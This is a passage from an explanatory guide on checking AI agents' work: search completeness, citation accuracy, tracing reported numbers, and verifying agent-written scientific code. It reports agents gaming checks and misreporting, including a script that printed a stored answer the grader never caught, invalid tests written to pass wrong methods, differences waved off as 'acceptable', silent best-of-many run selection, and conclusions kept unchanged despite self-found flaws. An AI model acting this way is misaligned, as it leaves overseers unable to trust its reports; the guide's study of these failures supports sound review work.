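Let *N* be the true total, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> the shares that searches A and B find, and *p*<sub>AB</sub> the share that both find. The formula gives *N* × *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>AB</sub>, which equals *N* only if *p*<sub>AB</sub> = *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub>. Shared blind spots make *p*<sub>AB</sub> larger than that, so the estimate is too low.

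The estimate can also be too high. If one agent concentrates on the tests and the other on the main program, their findings will overlap very little, which inflates the estimate. If the team divided the files between the agents, the estimate is meaningless.

Data from Qin and Xie allow a rough test of the formula. They recorded whether Codex with GPT-5.4 reached a needed file in each task, and whether a separate ranking program put one among its top 20 files. The benchmark's labels show how often both failed, which can be compared with what the formula would predict from the other results:

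| Ranking program | Both found a needed file | Only the ranking did | Only Codex did | Neither, by the formula | Neither, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by similar meaning | 50.9% | 17.8% | 22.0% | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, by similar meaning | 62.7% | 16.7% | 10.1% | 2.7% | 10.5% |
| RepoMap, by code structure | 59.2% | 12.5% | 13.6% | 2.9% | 14.6% |

The formula's estimate was too low each time, and for RepoMap the true figure was five times the estimate. These figures count tasks rather than places in one repository, so the error may be a different size when searching a single repository. But the searches tended to fail on the same tasks even though they worked in quite different ways. Two runs of one model would probably share even more of their misses.

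The team should treat the estimate of about three missing items as a likely minimum and keep looking. An estimate of zero would be only weak evidence that the list was complete, because two identical searches always give that estimate, even if both missed the same items.

### "There are none"

An empty result shows only that particular search terms matched nothing in a particular set of files. To support a claim that the repository contains no instances of something, the agent's report needs to include the search terms, the files searched, and a test showing that the same search finds a known case.

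Suppose the team has replaced every read it found, and an agent reports that none are left. The team can test the agent's search by running the same search on the version from before the cleanup, which contains 47 known reads. If the search finds only 31, it would also have missed many of the reads that might remain. The team can then examine the 16 missed reads, correct the search, and repeat it on both versions.

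When no earlier version is available, a similar item can serve as the known case. The team might know that a shell script, a hidden build file and a call to `get_setting()` all read another setting, `RETRY_LIMIT`. The same search, with only the name changed, should find all three. Finding one ordinary read would show that the tool works, but not that it covers hidden files. The test must also use the same folder, tool and options, because in the Cursor bug a search from the shell succeeded while the agent's own tools returned nothing. Another user exposed a similar fault, described in *Agent Grep and Glob tools return zero results for all calls*, by asking the agent to run a few searches that were certain to have matches.

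The transcript should show that the search covered the right folder and finished with no matches, rather than failing or timing out. It should also show searches for more than one form of the name. Searching for only part of the name, such as `TIMEOUT`, gives more false matches than searching for the full name but can reveal names that the program builds from parts.

Some negative claims are easy to overlook because the agent's report never states them. An agent that proposes writing a new function usually implies that no existing one would work. The Cursor user complained that empty searches led agents to write code that the project already had. Yang, Wu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model proposed restructuring a program when changing its configuration would have been enough. It's worth asking what search the agent ran before it proposed adding something.

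Sometimes the answer is outside the repository. Qin and Xie included 50 reported problems that the maintainers had traced to another project, an external service or a user's mistake. To detect these cases, they had three ranking programs return nothing when the best match scored below a threshold. This lowered each program's overall success rate because the threshold also rejected many cases where the needed file was present. Low-scoring matches are therefore not good evidence that the repository has no answer.

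The final claim should be no broader than the search. For the old setting, an accurate claim might be: "The search found no reads by name or through `get_setting()` in the 400 tracked files at commit 3f2a91c, but it would not find names built at runtime." The team can reduce the remaining risk by logging every attempt to read the setting for a few weeks before deleting it, although this could still miss a script that runs once a year.

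## Checking claims against their sources

Suppose the agent doing Job B reports that all 60 sources in the documentation are real. The team still doesn't know whether those sources support the statements that cite them. A citation can fail in five ways, and it makes sense to check for them in this order:

| Check | Example of a failure | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | An invented paper or web address | A program |
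| Its details are right | A real paper with the wrong authors or year | A program, for most details |
| It is the work the writer meant | An identifier that leads to a different paper | A program can flag a mismatch, but a reader has to resolve it |
| A passage supports the claim | A paper on the right topic that never reports the number | A program can find a quotation, but a reader has to judge it |
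| The claim keeps the source's qualifications | A result in mice that becomes a result in people | A reader |

The easiest checks, such as automatically confirming that a cited paper exists, come first because they save reviewers from searching for supporting passages in made-up papers. A team may be tempted to stop once these checks pass, but with recent agents that search the web, the checks mostly catch the rarer errors.

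### Invented addresses and dead links

Many of an agent's sources are web pages, so the first step is to see whether the address opens. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested addresses from ten models and agents with web access. They separated invented addresses from dead ones like this:

1. A program requests the page. If the page loads, the address works.
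2. If the server returns an error or there is no connection, the address has failed. The exception is error 403, which publishers' sites often send to automated visitors.
3. The program looks up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is dead. If it has none, the address counts as invented.

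Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of web addresses failed and 3% to 13% were counted as invented. A deep research agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on both measures. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of addresses failed, but most of those were dead links.

Dead links and invented addresses need different responses. A dead link usually means that the agent found a real page through an outdated search index, and the team can read the archived copy. If the agent invented the address, the statement may have no source.

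The archive is incomplete, so a real page that went offline before the archive saved it would count as invented. This error would make the figures for invented addresses too high, although Rao and colleagues call them conservative.

They also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that sorts addresses into live, dead, likely invented and unknown. Three models used it while answering 435 questions and could replace bad addresses before finishing:

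| Model | Failed addresses without urlhealth | With urlhealth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the "under 1%" figure is a little low. The paper's breakdown of the final answers lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely invented and another 0.6% as dead. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked it. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 unclassified addresses from answers written without the tool, and 11% were dead. Someone should therefore open the unclassified addresses by hand.

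The agent also has to act on the warnings. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. Another agent might pass the check by substituting any page that loads. The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to produce fewer broken links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex. For the 11 proprietary models, 94% to 100% of links worked, and GPT-5.4 had one failed link out of 2,159. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and rules. Neither study covers the models released in the fall of 2026.

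### Wrong details and wrong papers

A working link can lead to a different work from the one cited. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented papers from real ones cited with the wrong authors, title, year, venue or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). It cites an analysis by Ansari (2026) of 100 faulty citations in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two-thirds were completely fabricated, and all 100 had several wrong details.

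A program can look up each DOI in a catalog such as Crossref and compare the title, authors and year with the reference. When the titles differ, a reader has to work out whether the title or the DOI is wrong. The surrounding text often helps, for example by naming the study.

It is safer not to let a language model write references. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, a Chinese news report, the journal PNAS retracted a commentary in July 2026 because its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. They did not check the result, and public databases had no record of most of the dozen or so references. A reference manager does the same job by fetching the record for each identifier.

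### Invented references in print

Authors and journals often miss references that an existence check would catch. In *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to The Lancet, Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one invented reference:

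| Year of publication | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 2026, first seven weeks | 1 in 277 |

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that compared each reference with the official record for its identifier, then searched four databases for the references that did not match. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, with a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of its detections may be false.

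CIDRAP's article also shows why a checker should go to the original source when possible. It describes "91% of 2,564 papers affected" as having one or two invented references, and 246 papers as having three or more. Those counts add up to 2,810, and 2,564 is 91% of 2,810, so 2,564 must be the number of papers with one or two invented references, not the total number affected.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a larger estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched several databases for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, but the share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase since then to invented references, and estimate that there were 146,932 in 2025.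 Their method estimates the total but cannot identify which unmatched references are fake.

The two audits differ widely even on biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that invented references had reached 0.27% of those in PubMed Central by August 2025, or about one in 370. Topaz's figures for the end of 2025 imply about one in 7,600. One likely reason is that Topaz's audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented paper is less likely to have one. The audit also did not estimate how many invented references it missed, so its figure of one paper in 277 is probably too low.

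Existing safeguards stop only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) also reports nonexistent references in nearly 300 papers, most of them from 2025, at three language-technology conferences.

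Neither large audit separates coding agents from other possible sources of invented references, such as chatbots, writing assistants and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers). The counts are good evidence that authors, moderators and reviewers overlook invented references, but they don't provide an error rate for Claude Code or Codex.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

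Agents that search a database as they work rarely invent papers, but they often cite the wrong ones. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three open-weight models unresolved biomedical questions. The models had no established answers to reproduce, so they had to search medical databases and cite what they found.

Of the 4,863 cited identifiers, about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the program sent too many requests and counted the resulting temporary failures as missing records. An existence check should therefore retry failed lookups before reporting a source as invented.

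Jeong then used a language model, GLM-5.1, to rate whether the existing sources supported the claims that cited them, based on each source's title and abstract. Of 4,649 citations, the model rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it.

If the team's 60 sources failed at the same rate, about 10 would not support the statements that cite them. Checking that each source exists would catch none of those 10, because all 60 exist.

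In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and cited PubMed record 34407296. That record is real, but it describes an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, so only the identifier was wrong. Comparing the record's title with the trial's name would have exposed the mistake. It is harder to catch a citation to a paper that is on the right topic but lacks the stated result. The 15.9% includes both kinds of error.

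The estimate depends on who judges and how strictly:

| Method | Citations that did not support the claim | Equivalent out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, title and abstract | 15.9% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, title and abstract | 10.6% | 6 |
| Full text, 149 citations | 16.1% | 10 |
| Weak partial support also counted as failure | Up to about 25% | 15 |

Checking the full text instead of the abstract could have lowered the rate, since a paper may support a claim that its abstract doesn't mention. The rate hardly changed, but with only 149 citations the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

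A human reader without medical training checked 50 citations, chosen to include many that the models had rejected or disagreed about. The reader rejected 6, GLM-5.1 rejected 18, and Opus 4.7 rejected 11. Either the models were too strict, or the reader accepted papers that were merely on the right topic. Jeong plans a study with medical experts to find out which.

The rate also varied by model, from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 to 56.7% for GLM-5.1, although only 97 of the citations came from GLM-5.1. Most came from DeepSeek-V4, so the overall rate mainly reflects that model's performance. Answers that met the benchmark's standard for citing real evidence were about as likely to contain a bad citation as those that did not, so a few good citations in an answer are weak evidence that the rest are good.

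Jeong also found that about 11% of the extracted claims were only fragments of references, which the judge had marked as unsupported because they contained nothing to support. The published rates correct for this. A team using a model as a checker should make sure the model receives the whole statement.

Proprietary models have the same weakness. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, 81% to 96% of the models' citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the stated facts. For Codex, the figures were 92% and 54%.

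Those scores look much worse than Jeong's, but Onweller and colleagues used a stricter standard. They failed a citation if the evidence was missing or uncertain, while Jeong had a separate category for partial support. If partial support counted as failure, 62.6% of the citations in Jeong's study would fail. Onweller and colleagues also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which the agent may not have intended.

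More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked, so a long list of working links is no reason to check a report less carefully. Onweller and colleagues suggest that agents mix up facts when they combine many pages.

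### One citation through all five checks

Here is an invented entry from the team's list. The documentation states that "adding random delays to retries cuts server load by half" and cites a 2021 paper called "Retry storms in shared services". The agent gives the verdict "supports" and quotes a passage.

| Check | What the team does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A program looks up the DOI | It finds a record |
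| Its details are right | The program compares the record with the reference | The title and authors match, but the record is from 2019 |
| It is the work the writer meant | A reader searches for the title | The authors published a short version in 2019 and a longer one in 2021; only the longer one measures server load |
| A passage supports the claim | The reader finds the agent's quotation in the 2021 paper | "Peak load fell by 48% when clients added random delays" |
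| The claim keeps the source's qualifications | The reader looks at the methods and limitations | The result comes from a simulation in which every client added delays, and the benefit disappeared when fewer than a third did |

The verdict should be "supports in part". An accurate statement would be "In a simulation, random retry delays cut peak server load by about half when every client used them."

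The mismatched year was a sign that the reference pointed to the wrong paper. A program that automatically changed 2021 to 2019 would have made the reference consistent without correcting that error. It is better for the program to flag a mismatch and leave the correction to a reader.

The agent's quotation was also accurate, so a program that searched for it would have passed the citation. The missing conditions were elsewhere in the paper. In Job B, the agent looks for a passage that would overturn each "supports" verdict, and the passage about fewer than a third of clients is the kind it should have reported. Other qualifications that often disappear are the group studied, the period covered, the size of the uncertainty, and the difference between a cause and an association.

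### Finding the agent that made the mistake

If the agent divides the 60 sources among subagents, a citation can go wrong whenever one agent passes its findings to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors in three open-source research systems, where some agents find and summarize pages, others write notes from the summaries, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the final report.

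The method compares each agent's output with the input that agent received. It looks for four errors: a statement that the input does not support, reliance on input that had no citation, a missing citation, and a citation that covers only part of the evidence. To find where an error began, the method starts with a faulty sentence in the final report and checks whether the orchestrator misstated or miscited its input. If not, it repeats the check on the agent that supplied that input. A language model makes the comparisons, and its verdicts matched human verdicts for 76% of 50 sentences.

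| System | Final-report errors traced to the orchestrator | Most common kind of error in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 84.7% | Missing or incomplete citations, or uncited input |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% | Missing or incomplete citations, or uncited input |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | Statements that the input did not support |

These figures make the subagents look more reliable than they were. Tracing works backward and stops at the first error it finds, so when both a subagent and the orchestrator made a mistake, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. Many subagent errors also never reach the final report. In AI-Q, the agents that wrote notes made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator.

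Agents that worked on one document at a time had the lowest error rates, from 0.9% to 14.9% of samples. When AI-Q's search agent summarized all the results of a query together, the error rate was 62.0%.

Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator original excerpts instead of notes raised the share of claims that their cited sources supported from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could account for some of each gain. The excerpts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, so that change looks more promising.

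For Job B, the team could give each subagent one source and have the main agent copy the subagents' quoted passages into its report instead of summarizing them. A checker who doubts a verdict can first compare the report with the subagent's quoted passage. If they differ, the main agent introduced the error. If they match, the checker can compare the passage with the source.

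## Checking numbers, code and analyses

The evidence for a number that an agent has calculated is in the agent's own files, whereas the evidence for a citation is outside its work. To check the number, a checker has to find the run that produced it. The code behind that run may also contain a bug, and the analysis may not support the conclusion.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues (2026), tested nine agents on writing follow-up papers to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Each agent chose a direction, ran experiments and submitted a paper with its working folder. A language model then judged the integrity of the 135 submissions, and only 21 passed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that most of the unsupported numbers they examined were real, although commentators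 often describe integrity failures as fabrication.

The judge recorded little outright cheating. It found that code did not match the paper in 52% of the relevant checks, that numbers could not be traced in 38%, and that results were hard-coded in only 1%. In a typical case, the paper reported 400 rounds of training but the logs showed 320.

To examine individual numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 of them by hand, from 18 submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. They sorted the other 211 by what the agent's files contained:

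| What the files contained | Numbers |
|---|---|
| A result with this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| This value, but only for another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| No result with this value | 6 |

The wrong source therefore accounts for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already traced, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. Some of the other six came from earlier papers, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so these six are not necessarily inventions.

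The mix-ups took several forms:

| What went wrong | What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong method | A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the method it was meant to beat |
| Wrong number of runs | An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | The error of another arm of the experiment |
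| Unrelated line | A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

The study's figures imply that about a quarter of the results in one sample of papers, and a third in the other, lacked proper support. Both labelers were on the research team, but they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labeled. When one of them relabeled 20 earlier numbers, every change was toward "wrong source", so the count of misattributions may be slightly low. The four-in-five share comes from one benchmark and could be quite different for other kinds of work.

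### Why finding the number is not enough

Searching an agent's files for a reported number is a weak test of whether the number is supported. An agent's folder can contain thousands of numbers, so chance matches are common. One agent's files contained the value 0.1000 in 24 places. In a study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. When they changed the final digits of numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

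An invented example shows how this happens. A team asks an agent whether a new policy for retrying failed requests works better than the old one. The agent tests both and saves eight results:

| Run | Policy | Load | Requests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Normal | 4.1% |
| 2 | Old | Normal | 4.6% |
| 3 | Old | Normal | 4.5% |
| 4 | New | Normal | 3.1% |
| 5 | New | Normal | 2.2% |
| 6 | New | Normal | 3.4% |
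| 7 | Old | Heavy | 9.0% |
| 8 | New | Heavy | 7.8% |

Its report contains this table and concludes that the new policy halves failures under normal load:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load, average of three runs | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Heavy load, one run | 9.0% | 3.4% |

Both figures for the new policy are wrong. The 2.2% comes from the best single run, and the average of runs 4 to 6 is 2.9%, so failures fell by about a third. The 3.4% comes from run 6, which used a normal load. The new policy barely helped under heavy load.

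A search of the files would find 2.2% and 3.4% and accept both. The 4.4% figure is correct, but the search would reject it because the agent calculated it as an average and no single run produced it.

To trace a number properly, the team can work through these steps:

1. Write down everything the number is meant to describe: the quantity, the method, the conditions, the data, and whether it is a single result, an average or a measure of spread.
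2. Find where the number entered the report. If a script wrote the table, read the line that selects the runs. If the agent typed the number, look in the transcript for the tool result that it came from.
3. Open the settings saved with that run and compare them with the description. A folder called `new_policy_final` may contain a run of the old policy.
4. Recalculate any average, difference or percentage from the individual results.
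5. Check that the run took place after the last change to the code.

Preventing these errors is easier than finding them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values from result files automatically instead of retyping them. They expect this would remove most of the misattribution they saw, but they did not test it. A script can also select the wrong run, but a reader can then find the mistake in one line of code. The team could also require a run number beside every result in the report.

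### Why the agent's approval is not a test

Even a number from the right run can be wrong because of a bug in the program. The best accounts of checking agents' scientific code come from the eight projects in OpenAI's field report of July 2026, most of them in genetics. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes how the people involved verified each project.

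In seven of the projects, people spent most of their effort deciding what would count as correct, building the tests and investigating differences. The exception was HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing data. There the agent built its own tests, which only had to check that the faster program produced exactly the same output as the old one.

The contributors also found that they could not rely on an agent's assessment of its own work to tell whether the work was complete. They wrote up their own projects, and Li and colleagues did not independently reproduce every result. People whose projects failed may also have been less likely to contribute. The collection therefore cannot show how often such projects succeed, but its detailed accounts of errors are useful to anyone checking similar work.

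**rustar-aligner.** STAR is a widely used program that works out where in a genome each piece of RNA came from. Its developers seem to have stopped maintaining it, so a group used Claude Code to rewrite its more than 20,000 lines of code in Rust. They tested the new program, rustar-aligner, by running it and STAR on the same 10,000 pieces of yeast RNA, called reads, and comparing the results read by read.

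The new code's agreement with STAR stalled at about 90%. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the test results worse, and the agent would undo the fix. The group made progress by letting the agent add diagnostic output to STAR as well, so it could follow single reads through both programs and see where they diverged. One recurring error was `>=` in the new code where STAR had `>`, which matters only when two values are equal.

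Final agreement was 99.815% for single reads and 99.883% for paired reads, excluding cases where STAR chooses at random between equally good positions. These figures cover only the five fields that the group compared. The group found further errors when it ran the program inside a complete analysis pipeline. One error added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average. Another dropped information that a later program needed, which made that program's estimates of gene activity worse.

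If the 99.883% agreement rate also held for the 186 million paired human reads used in another of the eight projects, more than 200,000 would differ. These differences could be harmless if they were scattered across the genome, but not if they were concentrated in the gene someone was studying.

The svb library compresses the numbers in files from a type of DNA sequencing machine. Its developer, James Ferguson, reports that the agent repeatedly substituted simpler, incorrect methods and wrote plausible but invalid tests, which those methods passed. He caught the errors by reading the code after every round.

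A test can pass even though the program is wrong if both contain the same mistake. For example, if a compression program mishandles negative numbers and the agent tests it only on positive ones, every test will pass. A better test for svb was to exchange data with an established library that uses the same format. If the agent had misunderstood the format, the library would have failed to read the data correctly.

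RustQC replaces 15 separate quality checks for RNA data. Its developer, Philip Ewels, found that the coding agent usually detected when its output differed from the original, but then called the difference "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" so that it could finish. Ewels instead relied on automatic comparisons with the original tools. The initial work took days, but matching the original output took another month. Many of the unusual cases appeared only in large, real data sets.

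A test can fail even when the program is correct. In HelixForge, which inserts known mutations into genetic data, one check raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agents responded by changing the program. When a test fails, someone should find out why before letting the agent change the code.

### Identical output, close agreement and known answers

The eight projects used three main standards of correctness:

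| Standard | Example | When it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical output | HI.SIM had to produce the same bytes as before | The program should do exactly what it did before | Mistakes in the old program, and inputs that nobody tried |
| Agreement within a tolerance | MHCflurry, which predicts immune targets, had to give nearly the same predictions for 315 test cases | A new language or library changes the rounding, or the method involves chance | Errors in anything that nobody compared |
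| Simulated data with known answers | New sampling methods in bayesm had to recover values chosen in advance | No earlier version exists, or it may be wrong | Features of real data that the simulation lacks |

Identical output is the easiest standard to apply because any difference counts as a failure. Choosing a tolerance requires judgment, and the team should do it before seeing the results, as with any acceptance criterion.

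The rewrite of bayesm, a statistics package, shows why a project may need more than one standard. Its programs do not calculate a single answer. They draw thousands of random values that show how plausible each possible answer is, so two correct versions will not produce identical output. The developers compared the average of these values for each quantity, using this measure:

gap = |new average − old average| ÷ old standard deviation

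Any gap above 0.25 counted as a failure. The basic rewrite passed. The agents then added two extensions, both of which had bugs at first.

One extension reproduced an existing method called HART. The reproduction's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of the 14 coefficients failed the 0.25 test, and the largest reported gap was 1.2 standard deviations. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it can stay high even when one set is consistently too large. The agents had used one fixed setting, while the original adjusted it for each coefficient.

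The other extension, which added a new way of drawing the random values, passed the 0.25 test on the first model despite two bugs. One bug reversed the program's estimates of how widely each quantity varied. This had little effect in the first model, where all the quantities varied by about the same amount. In a second model, one quantity varied about nine times as widely as the others, and the program failed to converge on an answer.

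The second bug biased a quantity that the comparison of averages did not include. The developers found it with a method called simulation-based calibration:

1. Choose a true value at random from the range that the model considers plausible before seeing any data.
2. Generate artificial data using that value.
3. Run the program on the artificial data, and count how many of its random draws fall below the true value. This count is the true value's rank.
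4. Repeat the process many times. The bayesm developers did so 500 to 1,000 times for each model.

If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely. The ranks from the faulty version were skewed to one side, and they evened out after the developers fixed the bug.

Simulated data can also make a program look better than it is. In a project to speed up the genome assembler hifiasm, the new version took 25.1% less time on simulated data but only 14.7% less on human data. Testing on both kinds of data is therefore worthwhile.

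### Running the analysis again

When an analysis addresses a new question and there is no earlier version to compare it with, the easiest check is a clean rerun. Someone copies only the scripts and raw data to a fresh environment, runs everything from the beginning, and compares the output with the report. This can expose a number the agent typed in directly, a script that depends on a leftover file, or a result from an earlier version of the code.

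Many analyses, including those written by people, fail to run in a clean environment. Li and colleagues cite a study that tried to run more than 9,000 published R scripts this way. At the first attempt 74% failed, and 56% still failed after automatic repairs. Nobody can confirm a result until they have fixed the script that crashed, but the crash does not show that the result was wrong, because it may mean only that a package is missing.

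A successful rerun shows that a script produces the number, but not that it calculates the number from the data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to search for the best way to reduce errors in a quantum computer. Its script printed a stored answer by default and ran the search only if someone changed a setting, which the grader never did. The agent had explained this in the script's comments, but a checker who only reran the script would have seen the right answer every time.

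A reviewer can catch this by changing the input in a way that should change the answer. In the retry example, the team could swap the labels "old" and "new" in the data, which should reverse the result. If the result stays the same, the script is not using the labels.

### Writing the analysis again

Rerunning code repeats every mistake in it. Independent reimplementation can catch some of them. Another person or agent writes the analysis from scratch, using the raw data and a description of the method but not the original code or results.

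Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested how well agents can reproduce a paper's results from its methods. They used 48 economics and political science papers that human reviewers had already classified as fully reproducible. For each paper, a model extracted a description of the methods and removed the numbers from the results tables. Seven combinations of model and harness then wrote new code to fill in the tables. The researchers hid the results because agents in early trials often copied them when they could.

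The agents' coefficients had the same sign as the originals in 78% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and harness. Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time. For the best pairing, GPT-5.4 in a harness called OpenCode, more than 80% of coefficients fell within the originals' 95% confidence intervals. These percentages leave out the coefficients the agents did not produce, an average of 18% of the total.

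A mismatch does not necessarily mean the original is wrong. When Kohler and colleagues used a model to trace the causes of mismatches, the most common was that papers described their methods incompletely or incorrectly. In one data set, for example, the code for Democrats was 200, but this was not in the paper, and one agent assumed it was 100.

The researchers also ran two of the combinations three times on 20 papers. About half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs, although a table's overall grade usually changed little. One failed reimplementation is therefore weak evidence of an error. The useful next step is to compare the two programs to see where they differ, which often reveals a choice that the report should have mentioned.

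A close match is better evidence, because two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same accidental bug. But if the same model wrote both, it may have filled a gap in the description with the same wrong assumption both times. Both programs will also share any fault in the data or method.

For the retry policies, the team could give a fresh session the eight results and ask for the average failure rate of each policy under normal load. It should return 4.4% and 2.9%. The disagreement with the reported 2.2% would lead the team to the error.

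### Counting the attempts

All of these checks can pass even if the agent tried something many times and reported only the best result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an example from InnovationEval, a study by David Owen (2026) at the research group Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. The task did not allow this selection, and without it little of the claimed improvement remained.

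The best of several attempts usually looks better than a typical one even when nothing has improved. Suppose all the attempts are equally good, and their scores vary by chance following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score will exceed the true average by this much:

| Number of attempts | Expected advantage of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
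| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

If a method averages 70% accuracy with a standard deviation of one percentage point across runs, the best of 20 runs will score about 71.9%. An agent could report that as an improvement of almost two points.

Choosing the best run separately for each data set makes the problem worse. With ten runs on each of three data sets, the average of the three best scores is inflated by 1.54σ. If the agent chose one run for all three, good and bad luck would partly cancel out, and the expected inflation would be 0.89σ (1.54σ ÷ √3).

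A reviewer can count the attempts by searching the transcripts, including those of subagents, for every command that started a run, then comparing the total with the results in the folder and the number in the report. The folder may be incomplete because the agent may have deleted or overwritten runs it didn't use. Trying many versions is a normal part of research, and it does no harm if the report gives the number of versions tried and the final score comes from a fair test. A fair test involves choosing one version, running it several more times on data that played no part in the choice, and reporting the average of the new runs.

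### Problems the agent found and did not fix

Sometimes the strongest objection to a result is already in the agent's own report. Fei and colleagues gave eight combinations of model and harness the same 100 research tasks, based on published papers whose results they withheld. This produced 800 runs. Another agent then read the code, logs and reports from each run and looked for 45 kinds of failure. These were some of the most common:

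| Failure | Share of 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| Overstated its results and concealed negative ones | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that its method did not support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that differed from its code | 72.1% |
| Used a circular test or a shortcut that could not show a failure | 69.0% |
| Left out an important limitation | 62.2% |

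The first row represents 660 runs. In one of them, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network. The abstract opened by reporting that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained 7.6% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. In its self-review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" but did not change the abstract. Retraining the network, or comparing the simple model with a basic forecast that repeats the last known value, would have taken little work.

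The percentages are probably less exact than they look. Three experts labeled 50 of the runs, and about 85% of the failures the judging agent reported in them matched the experts' labels. The study gives no agreement rate for individual kinds of failure, and it treats the group that includes the most common kind as less certain because labeling that group requires more judgment. The judging agent found an average of 16 kinds of failure per run, and a program sent back any analysis that lacked depth, which may have encouraged the agent to find more. Even if the true rates are much lower, these problems would still be common.

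Invented results were rarer and varied more between models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. This fits the finding about misattributed numbers. With the stronger models, a checker is more likely to find real work described wrongly than work that was never done.

A quick way to use these results is to read the limitations and any self-review before the abstract, then check whether each serious problem the agent mentions later changed the analysis or weakened the conclusion. It also helps to look at what the new method was compared with, because a large improvement over a broken alternative means very little.

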